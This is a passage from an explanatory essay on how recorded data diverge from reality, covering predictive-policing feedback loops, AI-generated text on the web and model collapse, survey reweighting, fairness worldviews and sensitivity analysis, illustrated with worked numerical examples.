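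In the long run, A's share settles at a value that depends on the starting counts and on early luck. Ensign and colleagues show that this value follows a beta distribution with the starting counts as its parameters. Starting from 2 and 1, A's share has only a 10% chance of ending within five percentage points of one half, the correct share. Starting from 80 and 40, luck hardly matters, and the share will almost certainly stay fairly close to two thirds. After another 1,200 discoveries, the average record would be 880 to 440. A larger initial record therefore makes the error more stable.

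A's share keeps growing only if something else is added, such as a force that always patrols the district with the most records instead of dividing its time in proportion. The ratio of records then goes from 2:1 to 3:1, 4:1 and 5:1, and A's share approaches 100%. In a similar 2022 experiment, described in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Chapman and colleagues simulated PredPol on randomly scattered crime, with police going to the ten top-ranked areas. Hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

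The other possibility is that crime rates really do differ, even slightly. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols. But by a rough calculation, if each district started with 100 records, B's share would reach 90% only after more than three trillion recorded crimes. The shift happens much faster in a model that discards old records. The researchers ran an urn model of this kind with Oakland's figures for two neighbourhoods, one with 609 recorded incidents and the other with 7. Estimated drug use justified sending 61% of patrols to the first, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them.

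### Discarding some of the discoveries

If districts A and B have equal crime but A gets two thirds of the patrols, officers should discover twice as many crimes in A. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by adding each discovered crime to the record with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone to the other district. New entries then arrive at the same rate for A (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9) and B (1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9), so A's share of the record drifts down to one half. If crime rates differ, the entries arrive in proportion to them.

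The method needs access only to the forecasting software's inputs. In 300 simulated years of PredPol, filtering the inputs this way brought the predictions to around the correct shares, though they still fluctuated a lot.

The correction assumes that the police choose where to go partly at random, with known probabilities. If they always go to the top-ranked district, the chance of going elsewhere is zero and the correction discards every discovery. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they are. Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers in A stop people more readily and find twice as much of it. The corrected record will then settle at two thirds for A, where the error began. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if this assumption is false. This is a serious limit, because much of the criticism of arrest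 data concerns differences in how officers behave.

### Crimes that victims report

PredPol argues in its defence that it leaves out arrests and drug offences. The company explains in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that police can enforce drug laws selectively. A burglary victim, by PredPol's argument, can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the model doesn't directly influence the next record. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because drug use seldom has a victim who calls the police, and most drug reports presumably begin with an officer.

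The urn model partly supports the company. It produces no feedback loop when the record contains only residents' reports. Ensign and colleagues also consider a record that gives equal weight to officers' discoveries and residents' reports, and assume that the reports are accurate. For the two Oakland neighbourhoods above, their formula then gives the first about 66% of patrols, compared with a correct share of 61%. Without residents' reports, the first neighbourhood got 100%.

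But it is generous to assume that the reports are accurate. In the burglary example, residents' reports alone give A two thirds of the patrols. Adding officers' discoveries doesn't correct this, because the reports determine where officers patrol, and officers discover burglaries where they patrol. Victims' reports can therefore stop the error from growing, but they don't remove the original error, as the Bogotá simulation showed.

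Field trials also suggest that the loop is weak for some crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to four arrests, far too few to change the record much. The Markup reports that PredPol's founders found similar arrest rates for people of colour in Los Angeles whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have had the same problem.

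In the Baltimore simulation, ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to find high-crime areas, also produced feedback. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was on average less biased and more accurate than hot-spot policing, but its bias grew faster. When the researchers trained PredPol on all recorded crimes from 2018 and 2019, the feedback loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the error depends on the city and the crimes in its record.

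### How much of the web AI writes

Language models learn from the web, where people now publish a great deal of text written by language models. Estimates of its share range from about 10% to 50%, largely because researchers count different things.

Most pages in any snapshot of the web are old. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026 and found signs that AI had written or substantially edited 10% of them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. However, the Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, notes in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages have a date that software can read.

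Studies of new material give higher figures. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that AI wrote or helped write 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, puts AI's share of new English articles at about 50% since early 2025. The three detectors Graphite used wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of articles it generated with AI models. Graphite did not test them on AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

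Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful estimate for the whole web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors, using pages from before 2022 to measure how often detectors flag human writing as AI. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Among English-language pages, the figure was 33%, more than three times Pew's, although both studies used the same archive and main detector.

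Part of the difference between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% comes from the correction for detector errors. If the detector catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, Pew's 10% becomes (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) = 13%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of what the crawler had captured. If none of the short pages contained AI text, their 33% would be 19% of all English pages. The remaining difference between 13% and 19% may come from where each study set the detector's threshold and how it extracted the text.

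Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9% to 24.4% for their overall figure, which understates the uncertainty. Nobody has a large set of real web pages known to be AI-written, so they used benchmark texts to measure how much AI text the detectors miss. By their own model's estimates, their second detector was hardly better than chance on web pages. For languages other than English, the main detector caught only 36% of test texts from 2023-era models. If it catches more of the text from today's models, their 17% estimate for pages with no English is too high.

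Counting whole sites gives a similar result. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) judged each English-language site by 15 of its pages and classified 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The method mislabelled 0.12% of human-written test sites. The paper treats 20.9% as a lower bound because the free detector it used misses text from the newest models.

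AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, compared with 11.6% of pages from the most central ones and about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. A developer could avoid much of it by preferring well-linked sites, but would lose most small-business and personal pages.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites resembled one another more than other sites did (an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053) and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant rise in false statements. A model trained on this web could represent people as more cheerful than before, even though only the writing has changed.

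### Training on the output of earlier models

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this loop in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), training each model on the output of the one before. In the resulting process, known as model collapse, rare cases disappeared first, and after several generations the text became repetitive or meaningless.

Chance alone can remove rare cases. Suppose one document in a large collection mentions a village festival. A perfect model learns from the collection and writes a new collection of the same size, and the next model learns only from the new one. The chance that no new document mentions the festival is about 37%. If five documents had mentioned it, the chance would be below 1%. Once the festival is missing, no later model can learn about it. Over many repetitions of this process, the festival eventually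 vanishes in nearly all of them but becomes more common in a few, so its average share stays the same, as in the urn.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error in real models besides limited samples: models can't represent every distribution exactly, and training doesn't find the best model. Sampling that favours likely answers makes the errors worse. At a temperature of 0.5, an answer with a 10% share falls to 1.2% after one generation and 0.015% after two, however large the dataset.

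Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that such experiments discard the original data, whereas data on the web accumulate. For a simple linear model, they proved that error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error if new data are added to the old. In the festival example, the original document stays in the collection, so the festival becomes a smaller part of it but can't disappear.

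Later work supports this reply, but only under some conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical assumptions. The amount of fresh data matters too. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, drifted steadily from the true distribution when only 10% of each round's data was fresh. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has reliable labels. Often none of these is true of developers who crawl the web.

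It is hard to say how much of this applies to commercial language models. Most web pages still appear to be human-written, and people choose and edit much of the AI text they publish. Dolezal and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether many different models learning from one another's text degrade in the same way as a single line of models. Developers can avoid the loop by relying on crawls from before 2022, which contain almost no AI text, but these become more outdated every year, which creates a distribution shift.

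Keeping the original data solves only part of the problem. Research on model collapse usually treats the original data as the truth and measures how far later models drift from it. If the original data included too few women engineers, a model that never drifted would still underrepresent them.

### Changing the record or changing the world

In the urn model, patrols change the share of crimes that enter the record without changing the amount of crime. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, may have had a similar problem. It overestimated flu from 2011 to 2014, and Lum and Isaac report that many people blame changes to Google's search suggestions, which prompted healthy people to search for flu.

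Other loops change the world itself. The Pittsburgh trial reported that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, though a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction. If patrols do deter crime, the next record will correctly show less of it where the police went. A force that trained a new model on that record might move its patrols away, and crime could return. Published pictures and text can also change the world if they influence whom people hire. Image searches did slightly change people's estimates of workers' ages.

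A victim survey can help tell the two kinds of loop apart, though it can't show whether the model caused a real change in crime.

Better data may not correct a model's error once the model's output has changed the world as well as the record. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rates a district as risky, and the bank stops lending there. Shops close, people lose their jobs, and within a few years residents really are less likely to repay. A complete and accurate record would now support the model's rating, because the bank's refusal to lend has made the district risky.

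## Correcting for what the record misses

How far a developer can correct a gap depends mainly on what they know from outside the training data. If they know population totals, they can reweight the data. If they have a better measure for some of the cases, they can recalibrate the record or change the label. If they have neither, they have to assume something about the world that they can't check using the training data.

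### Reweighting to known totals

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 800 from cities and 200 from the countryside, but a census shows that the population is evenly split. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

urban weight = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

rural weight = 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

If 70% of the urban respondents and 50% of the rural ones saw a doctor last year, the unweighted figure is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. Weighting changes it to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%. A developer can apply the same weights when training a model by multiplying the error on each person by that person's weight. For algorithms that can't use weights, Shahbazi and colleagues describe methods that duplicate examples from some groups and drop examples from others.

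Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because 200 rural people now stand for half the population. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted survey is about as precise as a random sample of 640 people, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing altogether. With no rural respondents, the rural weight would be 0.5 / 0, which is undefined. With one rural respondent, it would be 500, and half of the national estimate would depend on whether that one person had seen a doctor.

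Weights also fail if the recorded members of a group differ from the unrecorded ones. Suppose the survey could reach only the half of rural people who live near a town, and only 20% of the others saw a doctor. The true rural figure is then 35% and the true national figure 52.5%, so the weighted estimate of 60% is still too high. Weighting can also make the estimate worse. If 90% of the unreached rural people had seen a doctor, the true national figure would be 70%, and weighting would have moved the estimate away from it, from 66% to 60%. In both cases the weighted sample matches the census. Differences between the recorded and unrecorded members of each group probably explain why weighting didn't correct the Household Pulse survey's estimate of vaccination.

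Weighting assumes that, within each group, whether someone is in the data is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", a confusing name because the chance of being missing may differ greatly between groups.

### A better measure for some of the cases

Population totals don't help when the recorded values themselves are wrong. For that, a developer needs some cases with both the recorded value and a better one. The simplest correction adds the average difference between the two to the record's average:

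corrected average = recorded average + average of (better value − recorded value) among the checked cases

Suppose a company's hourly workers average 10 recorded sick days a year, and a confidential survey of 200 of them finds that they also worked through an average of 4 days of illness. The corrected average is 14 days of illness a year. If the number of unrecorded days varies between workers with a standard deviation of 3, the margin of error is about 0.4 days, however many workers the company has.

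This corrects the average but not the individual records. Adding four days to every worker's record doesn't help a model find the workers who are ill most often. Similarly, dividing by each district's reporting rate in Bogotá gave about the right number of crime hot spots, but often in the wrong places. A developer who has the better measure for enough individuals can train the model on it directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced medical cost with chronic conditions.

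The checked cases also have to be typical of the rest, which hospital patients with arterial blood samples usually aren't.

### What you see, or all equal

Sometimes no better measure exists, and developers have to rely on beliefs about how the record relates to the facts. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) set out two such beliefs in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They describe people as points in a space, where the distance between two people is how much they differ in ways that matter to a decision. The construct space contains people as they are, including qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as perseverance. The observed space contains what somebody recorded about them, such as their answers to a questionnaire on perseverance.

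The distortion of a recording process is the largest change it makes to the distance between any two people:

distortion = largest value of | true distance − recorded distance |

If two applicants are equally able but their test scores differ by 10 points, the distortion is at least 10.

The worldview "what you see is what you get" assumes that distortion is very small, so people who look similar in the data really are similar. The worldview "we're all equal" assumes that groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. Under this assumption, a large difference between groups in the record must come from the recording process.

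Suppose 100 applicants from private schools and 100 from state schools compete for 60 college places. The private applicants' scores start just under 90 and fall by half a point with each rank, and each state applicant scores 10 points less than the private applicant of the same rank. The college currently adds five points to state applicants' scores.

| Policy | Private applicants admitted | State applicants admitted |
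|---|---|---|
| Current bonus of 5 points | 35 | 25 |
| No bonus, if "what you see is what you get" | 40 | 20 |
| Bonus of 10 points, if "we're all equal" | 30 | 30 |

The scores alone can't settle whether to abolish the bonus or double it. Someone who trusts them should abolish it, because it turns away private applicants in favour of weaker ones, but someone who believes that the two groups are equally able should double it.

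Friedler and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict. If the record is accurate, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and forcing equal results for groups is unfair. But if the record distorts the differences between groups, treating similar records similarly discriminates against the group that the record understates. They also prove that their definition of fairness is too strict for any yes-or-no decision to fully satisfy, even with an accurate record, because any cutoff separates some people who are almost identical.

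"We're all equal" can also mean that groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't. For example, a college might hold that nobody should lose a place because of a poor local school. Friedler and colleagues combine the two interpretations because they lead to the same mathematics, but the claim that groups are equal concerns *W*, and the choice to treat them as equal concerns *V*. If state-school students got better degrees than private-school students with the same test scores, that would support the claim that the scores understate state-school students' ability, but no such result could prove or disprove the college's view.

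### How much of a difference is real

Most real cases probably fall between the two worldviews. A test can be unfair to a group that is also, on average, less well prepared. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, consider both pure worldviews unlikely to hold in practice, and propose a range between them. Let *α* be the fraction of the recorded difference between two groups that is real:

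real difference = *α* × recorded difference

*α* is 0 if the groups are equal and 1 if the record is accurate. A model passes the test if its selection rates for the two groups differ by no more than *α* times the recorded difference. At the college, 40% of private applicants and 20% of state applicants score at least 70, a difference of 20 percentage points. If half of that difference is real, *α* is 0.5 and admission rates may differ by up to 10 points. The current bonus produces exactly that gap (35% and 25%).

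Yeom and Tschantz also work out the cost of choosing the wrong value. Suppose a developer uses *α*′ when the real fraction is *α*. If *α*′ is too low, the model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can be at most

1 − ½ (*α* − *α*′) × recorded difference

A college that assumes the groups are equal when the whole difference between them is real will judge at most 1 − ½ × 0.2 = 90% of applicants correctly. If *α*′ is too high, the test can pass a model that shows a larger difference between the groups than actually exists.

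The test considers only selection rates, so a college could pass it by admitting the best private applicants and the worst state applicants. The range also leaves out some of the most misleading records. Districts C and D each had 48 recorded burglaries, although C really had twice as many as D. The recorded difference is zero, so no fraction of it can equal the real difference. The range doesn't cover Usaquén and Usme in Bogotá either, because the record would rank them in the wrong order. Even so, choosing *α* makes a developer state an assumption that usually stays hidden.

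### When a fairness rule finds the best model

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that under some conditions, training on biased data with a fairness constraint produces the model that is most accurate in the real world. Developers often expect such constraints to reduce accuracy.

In an invented example of their model, 300 applicants belong to group G and 100 to group H, and half of each group is qualified. The best possible rule, given the available information, selects half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people. The record is complete for G but includes only one in five of H's qualified applicants.

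| Group H | Qualified | Unqualified | Qualified, in the record | Unqualified, in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best rule selects | 40 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| The best rule rejects | 10 | 40 | 2 | 40 |

Ordinary training minimizes errors as measured against the record. For group H, the rule that is actually best makes 12 recorded errors (10 + 2), but rejecting everybody makes only 10, so the model learns to reject all of H.

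Under a fairness constraint called equal opportunity, the model must select the same share of the recorded qualified applicants in each group. The best rule meets this constraint because it selects 120 of 150 in G and 8 of 10 in H, both 80%. A model that rejects all of H must then reject all of G too, which raises its errors in G from 60 to 150. It makes 160 recorded errors in total, compared with 72 for the best rule, so training produces the best rule even though 80% of H's qualified applicants are missing from the record.

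The general model also allows for missing unqualified applicants and for wrong labels. Let *r* be H's share of the population and *η* the best rule's error rate. Let *β*₁ and *β*₀ be the shares of H's qualified and unqualified members who stay in the data, and *ν* the share of the remaining qualified members whom somebody has labelled unqualified. With unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

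(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r* [ (1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*)*β*₁ − *ηβ*₀ ] > 0

and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r* [ (1 − *η*)*β*₀ − *η*(1 − 2*ν*)*β*₁ ] > 0

In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.44 and 0.64. If the upper inequality fails, the model does better in training by rejecting everyone, and if the lower one fails, by accepting everyone. The upper one would fail if H were half the population, the best rule were wrong 40% of the time and only a tenth of H's qualified members were in the data. Its left-hand side would be −0.07, and the model would reject all applicants from both groups. But if H is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both inequalities hold no matter how many of H's members are missing or mislabelled, as long as some remain with correct labels.

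Blum and Stangl compare this with two other remedies. One is equalised odds, which requires a model to select the same share of qualified people from both groups, and the same share of unqualified people. The other gives extra weight to the members of H recorded as qualified, until their weighted share of H matches the qualified share of G.

| Can it recover the best rule? | Qualified members missing | Qualified members mislabelled | Both problems, in any combination |
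|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equalised odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Reweighting can fail when some people are missing from the data and others are mislabelled, because the two errors can offset each other. Suppose group H has 30 qualified and 90 unqualified members. Two thirds of the unqualified members are missing from the data, and half of the qualified members are labelled unqualified. The record then has 60 people, 15 of them labelled qualified. This matches the true rate of 25%, so reweighting changes nothing, and half of the qualified members still have the wrong label.

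### Where the proof stops working

Blum and Stangl's result also depends on assumptions that nobody can check in the biased data. One is that the groups have the same share of qualified people, which is a form of "we're all equal". Suppose instead that a smaller share of H is qualified, so the best rule selects 50% of G but only 20% of H. Suppose also that, in each group, the rule is wrong about 20% of the people it selects and 20% of those it rejects. It then selects 80% of the qualified people in G and 50% of those in H. Because these rates differ, equal opportunity would forbid the rule even if the data were perfect, making the model less accurate.

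The other assumption is that H's qualified members go missing, or get the wrong label, at random. Suppose instead that the data omit 30 of the 40 qualified applicants from H whom the best rule would select, perhaps because the strongest candidates took other jobs, but none of the 10 it would reject. The best rule then selects only half of the recorded qualified members of H, compared with 80% in G, so it again violates equal opportunity.

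Blum and Stangl accept that equal rates may not be realistic everywhere. They point to alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates, where the assumption is much easier to defend. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate model is already fair and meets a robustness condition. The main difficulty remains, because a developer with only biased data can't tell whether the most accurate model for the real world is fair.

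### Adding bias in controlled amounts

Sharma and colleagues used the same model of bias to test eight fairness methods, and a variant of one of them, on four real datasets and one synthetic one. They measured how accuracy and fairness changed as they deleted or relabelled more of the training data.

Three methods remained stable: two kinds of reweighing, and exponentiated gradient, which produces a randomised model. The others often became less fair as the bias increased, and one method's results were so erratic that they didn't fit on the researchers' graphs. The non-random variant of exponentiated gradient was also very unstable. Ordinary logistic regression with no fairness method was fairly stable, and often fairer than many of the fairness methods.

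The reweighing in this study needs no census. It gives each combination of group and label the weight

share of the group × share of the label / share of the combination

Suppose groups G and H have 100 applicants each, and the record lists 50 of G's and 30 of H's as qualified. H's qualified applicants get a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.15 = 1.33, and G's get 0.8. After weighting, 40% of each group counts as qualified. The method needs no outside figures because it assumes the groups are equally qualified. If 50% of each group were really qualified, the weighted data would still understate the rate for both.

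Sharma and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of a model trained with these weights, however few of the disadvantaged group's members remain. The guarantee is weak because the limit is about 16 times the error of the best model, even when every combination of group and label is equally common in the original data. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is 160%, which is higher than any possible error rate. The data needed for the guarantee also grow with the inverse square of the share that remains, so if a tenth of the affected people remain instead of half, the developer needs 25 times as much data.

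The experiment is good evidence that some popular fairness methods are fragile. It is weaker evidence that the stable ones would work on real records, because the researchers deleted or relabeled examples at random within each group and label, which is the situation where weights work best. The experiment didn't test nonrandom selection, such as a loan officer picking the applicants with steady jobs.

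### Fair in the data, unfair in the population

A model can satisfy a fairness rule on its training data but break it when used on the whole population. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that the remaining unfairness can hurt the same group that the original decisions hurt.

Suppose groups G and H each have 100 applicants who would repay a loan. A bank lent to all 100 in G, but in H it lent only to people with strong credit files and a few with average ones.

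| Applicants who would repay | G, all | G, in the record | H, all | H, in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong file | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average file | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Weak file | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The bank now wants a model that accepts strong and average files. Among good borrowers in the record, this model would accept 80% of G's and all of H's, which looks unfair to G. To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank accepts only strong files from H, which cover 40 of H's 50 good borrowers in the record, or 80%. But among all applicants who would repay, the adjusted model accepts 80% of G and only 40% of H. The original model, with one standard for everybody, would have accepted 80% of both. The adjustment penalised H because the bank's harsh treatment of H had left only its strongest applicants in the data.

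Kallus and Zhou looked for this effect in police stops under New York's Stop, Question and Frisk policy. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon and adjusted it to target the same share of innocent people in each racial group. They then reweighted the stops to match each police precinct's population in a 2010 census survey.

| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Among people the police stopped | Estimate for the city |
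|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |

Equalising the error rates for people with weapons too reduced the differences in the city but didn't eliminate them. Among innocent people, 15% of white residents and 22% of white Hispanic residents were wrongly targeted.

These estimates depend on a strong assumption. The census gives race and place but not the other details in the police record, such as the officers' reasons for suspicion. Kallus and Zhou assume that within each race and precinct, those details are distributed the same way among residents as among the people stopped. This is unlikely, since officers presumably stop people who look more suspicious to them than the people they let pass. Kallus and Zhou also capped the weights at 10, which keeps a few stops from dominating the results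 but leaves the least-policed precincts under-represented. The study shows convincingly that a model can be fair in police data but unfair in the city, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

### How large the unseen error would have to be

When nobody can measure an error, an analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large the error would have to be to change a conclusion. The analyst reports that size instead of defending one assumption, and readers can judge whether an error that large is plausible.

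In the weighted survey, 60% of people saw a doctor, which suggests that more than half of the population did. Suppose the survey could reach only half of rural people, who make up half the population, and that 50% of those it reached saw a doctor. For the national figure to fall to 50%, the rural figure would have to be 30%, which means only 10% of the rural people the survey couldn't reach would have seen a doctor. If more than 10% of them did, the conclusion still holds.

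The bank that lent to 50 of 200 applicants with few savings can do a similar calculation. Of those 50, 45 repaid. If all the refused applicants would have defaulted, the overall repayment rate would be 22.5%, and if all would have repaid, it would be 97.5%. The bank can calculate this range without assumptions, but it is too wide to be useful. Suppose, though, that the bank breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. To break even on all 200, it would need 140 to repay, including at least 95 of the 150 it refused, or 63%. The bank can ask its loan officers whether that is likely, or lend to a few such applicants at random to find out.

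The police record has 80 burglaries in district A and 40 in B. A has more burglaries than B unless its residents are at least twice as likely to report one. The Bogotá survey found that reporting rates differed between districts by a factor of about 2.5, so the record isn't enough to conclude that A has more. The same twofold difference in recorded car thefts might be enough. If a survey showed that residents everywhere report at least 60% of car thefts, reporting rates could differ by a factor of at most 1.67, which is too little to explain the difference.

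Several small errors can together explain a difference that none of them could explain alone. Suppose the police recorded 98.1% of reported burglaries in A and 86.4% in B, the rates of the best and worst forces in England and Wales. A's residents would then need to be only 1.76 times as likely to report a burglary, instead of twice as likely, to account for the whole difference. A sensitivity analysis covers only the errors that the analyst thought to include.

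Developers can apply the same method to a whole model by adding different amounts of bias to its training data, as Sharma and colleagues recommend, over a range that suits the model's use. The college can apply the method to its bonus without knowing exactly how much of the difference in test scores is real. Its current policy leaves a 10-point difference in admission rates, which is justified only if at least half of the recorded difference is real. If later degree results suggested that the real fraction was between a fifth and two fifths, the college would know that a bonus of five points was too small, though not what the right bonus was.
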